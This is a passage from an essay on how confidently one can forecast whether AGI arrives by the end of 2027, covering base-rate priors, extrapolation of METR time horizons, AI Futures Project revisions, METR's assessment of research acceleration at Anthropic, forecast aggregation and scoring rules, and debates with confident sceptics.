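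Davidson replies that a more realistic model wouldn't change the answer much. He tried one in which AGI requires multiple achievements, so that success is almost impossible at first and becomes more likely later. He set it to give the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years as the simple model. With 100 required achievements, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%. The estimates stay close because we don't know how many achievements are still missing, and there might be only one left.

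This reply doesn't cover someone who has good reason to think that several achievements are missing. Davidson calculates that, under Laplace's rule, one remaining achievement that researchers had pursued since 1956 had a 20% chance of being completed by 2036. Three such achievements, if independent, had only a 0.8% chance of all being completed by then. But independence is a very strong assumption. It means that if researchers had completed 997 achievements out of 1,000, we would learn nothing from their success about how hard the last three were. If the same method, or the same AI, can solve several of the remaining problems, it may solve them all at about the same time.

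### What the prior is worth in December 2026

These calculations give AGI a chance of somewhere between 0.1% and 1.5% for 2027, before anyone looks at AI itself. That is a reasonable place to start, but a forecaster then has to adjust it for everything the isolated observer doesn't know. In terms of likelihood ratios, this is how strong that evidence would have to be, in total, to reach a 10% or 50% chance:

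| Starting point | Chance for next year | Ratio needed for 10% | Ratio needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1.4% | 8 | 71 |
| Researchers' work, *f* = 1/300 | 0.5% | 21 | 190 |
| Calendar years, *f* = 1/300 | 0.27% | 41 | 370 |

A ratio of 41 isn't outlandish. Someone who spent 1956 to 2026 in isolation and then watched an AI agent write a large program would surely change their mind by a lot. But we would also expect much of what impressed them if AGI were still ten years away. A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Every estimate already includes the 70 years without AGI, and an estimate that uses increases in computing power as its trials also includes the growth of computing power.

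Very confident sceptics also need evidence beyond past failure. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at 1 in 10,000. To get that figure from past failure alone, *f* would have to be about 1/60,000, which implies that the median wait for AGI in 1956 was about 60,000 years. Davidson thinks it would be hard to justify anything below 1/3000. Confidence like the essay's has to come from an argument about what today's AI lacks and why nobody will supply it in the next six years.

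## Forecasting the next year from current trends

A forecaster who knew only how long researchers have been trying to build AGI would put the chance of it arriving in 2027 at between 0.1% and 1.5%. Most people who give a much higher figure have measured how fast AI is improving and projected that rate forward to the deadline. This method, *trend extrapolation*, can also support a confident prediction that AGI will not arrive by then, because the trend may fall well short of AGI.

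### Extending the time horizon

Forecasters most often extend METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months

horizon = current horizon × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>.

According to Faisal, AI's time horizon in November 2026 was about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months. METR published those results on 20 November, about 13.3 months before 31 December 2027. At that rate, the horizon would double 13.3 / 3.6 = 3.7 times by then, growing by a factor of about 13. If a working week is 40 hours, it would reach about 520 hours, or three months of full-time work.

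The doubling time matters most, and it has been getting shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The current doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2027, starting from 40 hours |
|---|---|
| 210 days, the historical rate | 150 hours (4 weeks) |
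| 135 days, the rate in early 2025 | 320 hours (8 weeks) |
| 110 days, the current rate | 520 hours (13 weeks) |
| 55 days, if progress became twice as fast again | 6,700 hours (over 3 years) |

People who extrapolated from current trends have recently underestimated progress. In March 2025, Todd projected where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026, and progress was faster than projected.

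The starting point is uncertain too, but that matters less. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, even though it had to estimate the time for some tasks that no person completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were off by as much as people's times differ from one another. At the current rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in only about four months, so an error of that size would shift any predicted date by about that long.

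A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed how 26 AI systems did on 228 tasks. For tasks that took between 2 and 30 minutes, length made little difference to difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, but most of those tasks were far shorter than three months.

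The weakest step in forecasting AGI from time horizons is deciding which horizon would amount to AGI, because nobody knows. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If they differ by a factor of 100, then AI that can do three-month software projects might manage only five-hour tasks in some other occupation, which would be enough to keep it from being AGI.

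The forecast is much shorter for the staff tasks inside OpenAI that Naam examined, where the horizon at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes. Multiplying by 13 gives about three and a half hours at the end of 2027. Even that may be too high, since Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. The stricter success rate explains some of the difference between three months and three and a half hours. But a forecaster who wants to know whether AI will be able to do office jobs has to choose between these numbers without help from the formula.

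Even for programming alone, experts keep changing the threshold. The AI Futures Project forecasts an *Automated Coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo had thought this would require a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, but reduced that to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6.

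METR's 80% time horizon was about three hours in May 2026. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take a little over nine more doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would get there in early 2029 and would reach Kokotajlo's old threshold that summer. On this trend, even the programming milestone would come more than a year after the start of 2028. A forecast of AGI before 2028 has to assume that progress will speed up, or that AI needs a much shorter horizon than Kokotajlo thought.

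### Greenblatt's 6%

Ryan Greenblatt's 6% chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 came mainly from trends like this one. When he published it in November 2025, METR's trend pointed to a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. He guessed that the horizon for engineering work inside an AI company was about half that, or eight hours. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, he thought AI would need to be doing practically all research engineering by December 2026, which requires far more than completing eight-hour tasks.

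He also expected delays after that point. METR compares AI with good engineers, but automating a whole company's engineering means beating the best ones at the hardest tasks. In the Redwood Research post, he noted that AI often needs more than a year to get from the first level to the second. Some skills would probably lag behind the rest. He thought one to four years might then pass between automated engineering and powerful AI. Even if AI had automated all engineering by the end of 2026, he would have put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 below 50%.

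Greenblatt considered several reasons why the trend might be too slow, apart from a sudden breakthrough:

- *AI will speed up AI research.* He agreed, but expected a large effect only later. Making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster.
- *The time horizon will start to grow faster than exponentially.* To matter by early 2027, the change would have had to happen almost completely within the next two doublings.
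- *Companies haven't yet learned to scale up reinforcement learning.* He had written in August 2025 that large increases in such training that year hadn't produced any very large jumps.
- *AI could barely do programming projects 18 months ago and is now decent at them, so another 18 months may be enough.* He had some sympathy with this one. The trend was short, and time horizons might be a poor way to extrapolate, so he gave more weight to very fast progress than the trend alone would justify.

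A year later, AI has advanced faster than he expected on most things that outsiders can measure.

| Expected in November 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 50% horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November 2026 |
| 80% horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Just over 3 hours in May 2026 |
| AI companies' revenue at a yearly rate of about $100 billion by early 2027 | OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached it by July 2026 |
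| AI makes research engineers about 1.75 times as fast | Disputed |
| No powerful AI | Holds so far |

If his guess about internal engineering work is still right, AI's time horizon on that work is now about 20 hours, or two and a half working days, compared with the roughly one day he had expected. The path to powerful AI in March 2027 required a horizon of two weeks by June 2026. AI is well behind that path, so the last row of the table is likely to hold until early 2027.

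Greenblatt also wrote down how different outcomes would change his forecast. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the path required, he would move his dates earlier, by an amount he didn't specify. If AI had kept up with the path through June, he would have put the chance of powerful AI at perhaps 15% by early 2027, 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031. Since AI didn't keep up on task length, someone who accepts his reasoning should put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 below 25%, unless AI research has sped up by much more than the task lengths suggest.

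### Nineteen months of revised dates

The AI Futures Project starts from similar trends but also models how AI speeds up its own development. Before *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo had already moved his median for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, because most of its writers expected things to take longer. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later and then earlier again.

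| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Not given for this milestone | 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | End of 2030 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 |

Eli Lifland, another member of the group, moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030 in the April revision. By August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can replace a company's human researchers as well as its programmers, would arrive before 2029. In the group's November update, every author thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

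The group changed its methods over time. Its December 2025 model had three stages, in which AI first automates coding, then learns *research taste* (the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments), and then improves itself ever faster. The group used METR's time horizon to date the first stage. In April the dates moved mainly because Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

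By August, the group had come to doubt that any particular time horizon would mark the end of human programming. It gave more weight to *uplift*, the ratio of programmers' speed with AI to their speed without it. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2. He thought the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That would put the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

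Uplift has a clearer endpoint than time horizon, but it is much harder to measure. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in April. METR had found between 1.04 and 1.2 in an experiment, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 was a compromise between these and other estimates.

The group also compares actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. In April 2026 it judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which would bring an Automated Coder in 2028. By August it estimated the pace at between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and how it averaged them. A pace of 75% would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

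The overall grade of 65% came largely from benchmark scores and data centre construction. A critic on the site Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction, and someone from the project replied that it had since passed the scenario's figure. Revenue is good evidence that AI does useful work, but the scenario reaches superhuman AI in 2027 because AI speeds up AI research, so a shortfall in uplift should count for more than it does in an average.

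### METR's visit to Anthropic

New evidence about that speed-up became public in November 2026. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", leaving out both this range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

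The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

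METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in *training compute*, the computing power used to train models, wasn't the explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore have to rely on a judgement that METR wasn't very sure of.

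METR had also tested Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, in September and found it substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results (METR, 2026). METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. A company can therefore be improving AI twice as fast while still depending on its human researchers.

### From a doubling to even odds

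METR's estimate greatly surprised the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. This roughly matches 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply, since 2<sup>0.8</sup> is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in the group's most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's estimates.

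The August figures help explain why the model gave it so little. An uplift of 2 that grows at Kokotajlo's rate reaches only about 2.5 by November. Greenblatt estimates that engineers would have to become about ten times as fast to speed up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7, because faster programming doesn't by itself provide more computing power or better ideas. AI would have had to speed up Anthropic's engineers far more than the model assumed, or help with much more than coding, to speed up the company's overall progress that much.

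The group then dated the SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the software speed-up for each point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
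| Run the old model but keep only the results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but they aren't independent because they rely heavily on recent data from one company. Some also rely on what its staff say about their own productivity.

The February date calls for the most caution. The old model simulates many possible futures, and the group kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. With Kokotajlo's estimates, fewer than 4% of the futures had a speed-up of at least that size, and those are the ones in which AI improves extremely quickly. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

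If a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event then seems to happen, either the model or the measurement is wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3, with AI's share of that just 1.2. Someone who had trusted the model in August should have moved part of the way towards METR's estimate and suspected that the true figure lay in the lower part of METR's range. The group looked for errors in its model but reached no firm conclusions about what had gone wrong.

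In the end, its members gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They named METR's report as the main reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks they moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and says he wouldn't be shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

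### Faster AI research and general ability

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but soon became uncomfortable with the explainer. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence only about AI research. The AI Futures Project's model treats TED-AI as a further milestone that automated researchers will reach by doing more of the same work. METR's report doesn't address whether this is right, and people who expect AGI much later usually deny it. They think AI will still need data from other fields, or practice at work whose results are hard to score, and faster AI research may not supply either.

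A forecast of TED-AI by the end of 2027 depends heavily on how likely an SAR is to produce it in time. Suppose two people both give an SAR in 2027 a 60% chance. One thinks an SAR would have a 70% chance of producing TED-AI before the year ends, and so gives TED-AI by then a 42% chance. The other puts that second step at 10% and gets 6%, so their forecasts would differ widely even if they agreed completely about Anthropic.

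The limited evidence on open-ended work favours the slower view for now. METR's staff found that none of the tests AI designed for them were useful. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. He thought researchers need to do much more work to understand the gap. An SAR would have to close part of that gap, because choosing what to research is itself open-ended.

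Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as a major cause but not *experimental compute*, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. In Greenblatt's model, if Anthropic's experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

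AI's own contribution is harder to estimate. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff reported by October that the latest model let them do their own work 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had used a factor of 7 in his explainer, which produced an overall speed-up of about 1.6. He later calculated that if the factor were 7, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its best AI models. He suspects that the researchers wouldn't agree.

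OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the full effect must be larger, and Tadepalli accepts that it probably is.

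METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This is better evidence than a poll, but it covers only one task, with an easily measured result.

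Tadepalli's figures explain much of the acceleration if it was at the low end. Multiplying 1.24 for experimental compute by 1.12 for AI's help gives about 1.4, the figure METR found when it included all developers. If progress doubled in speed, a factor of more than 1.4 remains unexplained. The factor of 1.24 is only a possibility, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how fast its experimental compute grew. Deciding between Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project therefore depends partly on whether Anthropic's progress doubled in speed, and METR's own alternative analyses don't settle that.

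He also mentions Google DeepMind. He and others had stopped counting it among the leaders, but its latest Gemini models have since done very well on benchmarks. If the companies with the best internal AI were pulling away from everyone else, DeepMind should have found it hard to catch up. This is weaker evidence than his other points, because Anthropic and OpenAI may still have much better models that they haven't released.

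### What large revisions imply

METR's report led many people to change their forecasts within about two weeks. Mowshowitz thinks some of them were correcting a mistake they should have noticed months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. He asks what they had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic. Someone who expects to move their dates earlier after the next report should move them now.

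If a forecaster can't predict the direction of their next revision, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance today can't also think it likely that they will soon give it 50%, because the average would then be above 10%. The chance that a probability *p* ever rises to a higher value *q* is at most *p*/*q*.

| Chance of AGI by the deadline, as of today | Highest chance of later reaching 50% |
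|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% |

In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave TED-AI a 10% chance of arriving by some point in 2027. By November, he and his co-authors gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If his own estimate was in the middle of that range, it had risen about fivefold. A well-calibrated forecaster who starts at 10% will reach 50% at most one time in five, so the change was large but not absurd.

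Someone who gives AGI by the end of 2027 a 0.1% chance makes a much stronger commitment, because they imply at most a 1 in 500 chance that evidence will give them good reason to move to even odds before the deadline. They might defend this by arguing that AGI needs an invention that benchmarks and productivity surveys can't detect, so even a dramatic report from METR should hardly affect the forecast. The forecast is much harder to defend if it is based on trends. One report on one company overturned a trend-based model that its builders had updated less than three months before, and more such reports could appear in 2027.

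The revisions also count against confidence that AGI *will* arrive by then. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, then back to about mid-2029, and has moved earlier again since. Some of these changes probably corrected earlier overreactions, though there are too few to tell. A reader of the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* asked how much each new data point should be expected to change the estimates. Another commenter recalled an older forecast by Cotra that assumed AI algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%. Cotra's figure had come mainly from one paper about one image-recognition task. The November forecasts depend almost as heavily on METR's report as Cotra's figure did on that paper.

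Forecasters with very different medians may still be fairly close on the next few years. In November, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. If Kokotajlo's figure is only a little above 50%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about four would be enough to move Erdil to it. Their deadline is the end of 2028, so Erdil's figure for the end of 2027 must be lower. But a forecaster whose median for full automation is 2040, as Erdil's is, still gives the next two years far more than a 1% chance.

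## How confident a near-term "no" should be

A forecaster estimating the probability of "no AGI by 31 December 2027" can start from three very different estimates of the chance that AGI will arrive. Laplace's rule, applied only to the record of past failure, gives about a 1.4% chance next year. A panel like LEAP might give 5%, but that is a guess, because LEAP's published answers show only that the figure is below 20%. The AI Futures Project's forecasts centre on 50%. These numbers are good enough to show how a forecaster can combine such views and what the result depends on.

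### Two ways to average

Suppose the forecaster gives the yearly prior a weight of 0.2 and the panel and the trend model 0.4 each. The plain average is

0.2 × 1.4% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 22%.

Another method is to average the *log-odds*. The forecaster converts each probability to odds, takes the logarithms, averages them and converts the result back to a probability.

| Source | Chance of AGI | Odds | Log-odds | Weight |
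|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly prior | 1.4% | 1 to 70 | −4.25 | 0.2 |
| Panel | 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 | 0.4 |
| Trend model | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The weighted average of the log-odds is −2.03, which means odds of about 1 to 7.6, or a 12% chance of AGI. The same three opinions therefore support either 78% or 88% confidence in "no".

The plain average and the log-odds average differ because they measure the distance between probabilities differently. 1.4% and 0.01% are close in percentage points, but in log-odds they are further apart than 1.4% and 50%. If the yearly prior were 0.01% instead of 1.4%, the plain average would stay at 22%, but the log-odds average would drop below 5%.

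Which method is better depends on what the weights mean. If the forecaster thinks that exactly one of the three sources is right, and the weights are the chances of each being right, the plain average is correct. A 40% chance that the trend model is right makes AGI at least 20% likely. Averaging log-odds makes more sense for people who each know something the others don't, because a well-informed person who says 0.01% rather than 1% has told us a lot. But it also gives overconfident people a lot of influence, and a single contributor who says 0% makes the average 0% whatever the others think.

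Changing the weights matters about as much as changing the method:

| Weights (prior, panel, trend) | Plain average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 13% | 5% |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 22% | 12% |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 32% | 21% |

A forecaster sets the weights by judgment, based on how much they trust METR's findings at Anthropic and whether they think faster AI research would soon produce AI that can do everything else.

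The three sources also define AGI differently. If AGI had to do physical work as well, the trend model's estimate might be 10% instead of 50%. Both averages would then be about 5% or 6%, so a forecaster should settle the definition before choosing a method.

### What it costs to be wrong

Once the deadline has passed, a *scoring rule* turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules.

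| Chance given to "no AGI" | Brier if right | Brier if wrong | Log if right | Log if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Under both the log score and the Brier score, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Giving a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive, instead of 90%, improves the log score by only about 0.1 if it doesn't arrive and worsens it by 2.3 if it does. The higher number therefore improves the expected log score only if the true chance of no AGI is above about 96%. Under the Brier score, the threshold is 94.5%.

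Someone who accepts the log-odds average believes "no" is 88% likely, and would expect a better log score from saying 90% than from saying 99% or 60%. The same is true for someone who believes "no" is 78% likely, but the margin over 60% is small, because 90% scores better than 60% only when the true chance is above 77%.

Neither rule can score a prediction that comes without a probability. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post, asks how anyone will grade the State of AI Report's undefined "AGI 2027". The report's compilers grade their predictions quite strictly, checking every condition and not just the easiest. They marked two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But they mark a near-certainty and a long shot the same way, so the grades can't show whether they were overconfident.

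Even when forecasters give probabilities, one outcome is weak evidence of who was better calibrated. Suppose one forecaster gives a 99% chance that 2027 will end without AGI, and another gives 90%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the first gets the better score, but their forecast made that outcome only 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 times as probable as the second's did. A reader who had trusted the two equally should move to 52% in favour of the first. If AGI does arrive, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.01 = 10 in favour of the second, and the reader's trust in the first should fall to 9%. If both made the same forecast every year, it would take about 24 years without AGI to build up a ratio of 10 in favour of the first.

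### The forecaster who always says no

Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* is about people whose job is to notice something rare, such as a security guard in a building that is almost never burgled. The guard learns to assume that every noise is the wind. He is nearly always right, but his presence makes no difference, and Alexander suggests replacing him with a rock that has the same answer written on it. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Rock is Strong* that he can see why people want such a rock, since it works for anyone who only needs to be right almost every time.

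For AGI, the rock would read "not this year". Suppose AGI arrives in the twentieth year after two people start making yearly forecasts. Vera gives "no" 100% every time. Tom gives it 95% for fifteen years, 80% for the next four as the evidence builds up, and 50% in the year that AGI arrives. Their total penalties are:

| | Vera | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, after 19 years | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier, after 20 years | 1 | 0.45 |
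| Log, after 19 years | 0 | 1.66 |
| Log, after 20 years | Infinite | 2.36 |

Vera is ahead on both scores in every year except the last, so anyone who chose an adviser by past accuracy would have chosen her and received no warning.

Alexander also warns about consulting several such people. A reader who is 99% confident in "no" should stay at 99% if three experts agree and their only reason is that predicted AGI dates always fail.

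Predictions about what AI will do in the meantime can distinguish a Vera from a sceptic who understands AI. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten of them, in game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. In each field, the author named a task they thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one they thought had about a 20% chance. The easier game-playing task was to play *Pokémon*, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. If the author is well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones.

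Such a list can separate two forecasters much faster than waiting for AGI. Suppose one gives each of five hard tasks a 20% chance and the other gives each 50%. If the tasks are independent and AI manages exactly three, that outcome is about six times as probable under the second forecast. Another year without AGI is only 1.1 times as probable under a 99% forecast of no AGI as under a 90% one.

These predictions also test the reasoning behind them. Before the end of 2025, some of Epoch AI's forecasters argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise quickly because companies train their models to do well on it and scores tend to climb fast once they start rising. Epoch's reviewer thought the arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that the final score still fell short of the forecasts. An argument for or against AGI in 2027 could also be broadly right and still lead to a wrong forecast.

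Unlike Vera, Marcus publishes detailed lists of predictions. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) put "no AGI this year" among his high-confidence predictions. He also reported that most of his seven predictions about GPT-4 from December 2022 still held for every model released in 2024. His sixteen successes out of seventeen for 2025 are impressive, but they don't show that his "high confidence" means 99%. If the predictions were independent, someone who is right 90% of the time would be about twice as likely to miss exactly one of seventeen as someone who is right 99% of the time.

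### Less than one chance in a thousand

Some sceptics are far more than 99% confident that AGI will not arrive soon. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%, and considered it less likely than Jill Stein running for the Green Party in 2028 and becoming US president. Three weeks later, in *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* (since retitled *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*), Bouchard's best guess was perhaps under 0.01%. In a later comment, Bouchard put the chance at much less than 0.01% for the next decade.

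Under this strict definition, AGI must learn from as few examples as a person does, be as reliable, adapt as well to new problems, and have ideas that are as original.

Bouchard's main argument is that today's AI learns far too slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of playing against itself to reach the top league of the video game *StarCraft II*. Even someone who had played for sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game at least 2,500 times faster. More data can't make up for this everywhere, because some work, such as therapy, is rarely recorded. Work also keeps changing, and a system that needs thousands of examples of each change will always be behind.

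Bouchard also argued that more computing power won't solve the problem, citing a calculation by Toby Ord. Ord estimated that another improvement from reinforcement learning as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would require a million times the computing power used to train xAI's Grok 4. A training run that large would use five years of the world's electricity. If language models can't become AGI, someone has to find a different approach, and Bouchard thought it extremely unlikely that one could go from first idea to working AGI in seven years.

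One of the essay's supporting claims has already failed. In November 2025, Bouchard wrote that language models hadn't produced a single correct new idea in any academic field, and might not even with a million times more data and computing power. Within a year, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The argument about slow learning survives, since a system can learn poorly and still prove theorems. But Bouchard had used the lack of new ideas as evidence that such systems barely generalise, so a forecaster who relied on that evidence should now be less confident that AGI won't arrive soon.

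Nuño Sempere also objected in the comments that the definition set the bar too high, because AI could automate all human work without learning as efficiently as people do. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, agrees with Bouchard that language models won't become AGI, but thought seven years could be enough for another kind of AI to do so. He pointed out that in 2018, language models were the subject of a paper or two that almost nobody took seriously, and the best AI couldn't pass a school science test for thirteen-year-olds. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on language models, and the models could do olympiad mathematics. Byrnes added that Wilbur Wright once thought powered flight was fifty years away and achieved it in two. Byrnes wouldn't have bothered to reply if Bouchard had written "less than 20%".

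Bouchard answered that other ideas took much longer. Researchers had the basic method for training neural networks in 1970, for example, but it didn't produce a breakthrough in image recognition until about 2011. Bouchard also said that the seven-year claim was an intuition, and that whether someone has already had the right idea seems basically unknowable. That is a sensible view of future inventions, but someone who can't tell whether the key idea already exists has little basis for putting the chance that anyone finishes developing it by 2032 below 0.1%.

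David Mathers, who works for the Forecasting Research Institute, objected, though he was a sceptic too. His median for AGI was about 25 years away, and he gave LEAP's scenario of rapid progress by 2030 only about a 2% or 3% chance. Bouchard thought that scenario less likely than discovering that John F. Kennedy was still alive. Mathers replied that Kennedy would be 108 and that a crowd had seen him shot. He also pointed out that better algorithms account for much of AI's progress and that nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, so Ord's calculation can't show that AGI is out of reach. His appeal to expert opinion was weaker, because the 23% he cited from LEAP for rapid progress was a predicted share of votes, not a probability.

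Bouchard's essay calls moving towards other people's forecasts "herding" and rejects it. That objection holds if the others are only copying one another, but their disagreement is evidence if one of them may have noticed something Bouchard missed. Giving 90% of the weight to Bouchard's 0.01% and 10% to another sceptic's 3% produces an average of about 0.3%, thirty times Bouchard's figure.

The hardest part of defending such a low number is allowing for a mistake in the argument. Bouchard claimed to be more than 95% confident in the original estimate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 10% chance of AGI by 2032 if it is. That alone makes the probability of AGI by 2032 at least 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%, five times Bouchard's upper limit of 0.1%. To stay under the limit, Bouchard would have to be at least 99% sure of the argument, or think AGI by 2032 very unlikely even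 if the argument is wrong.

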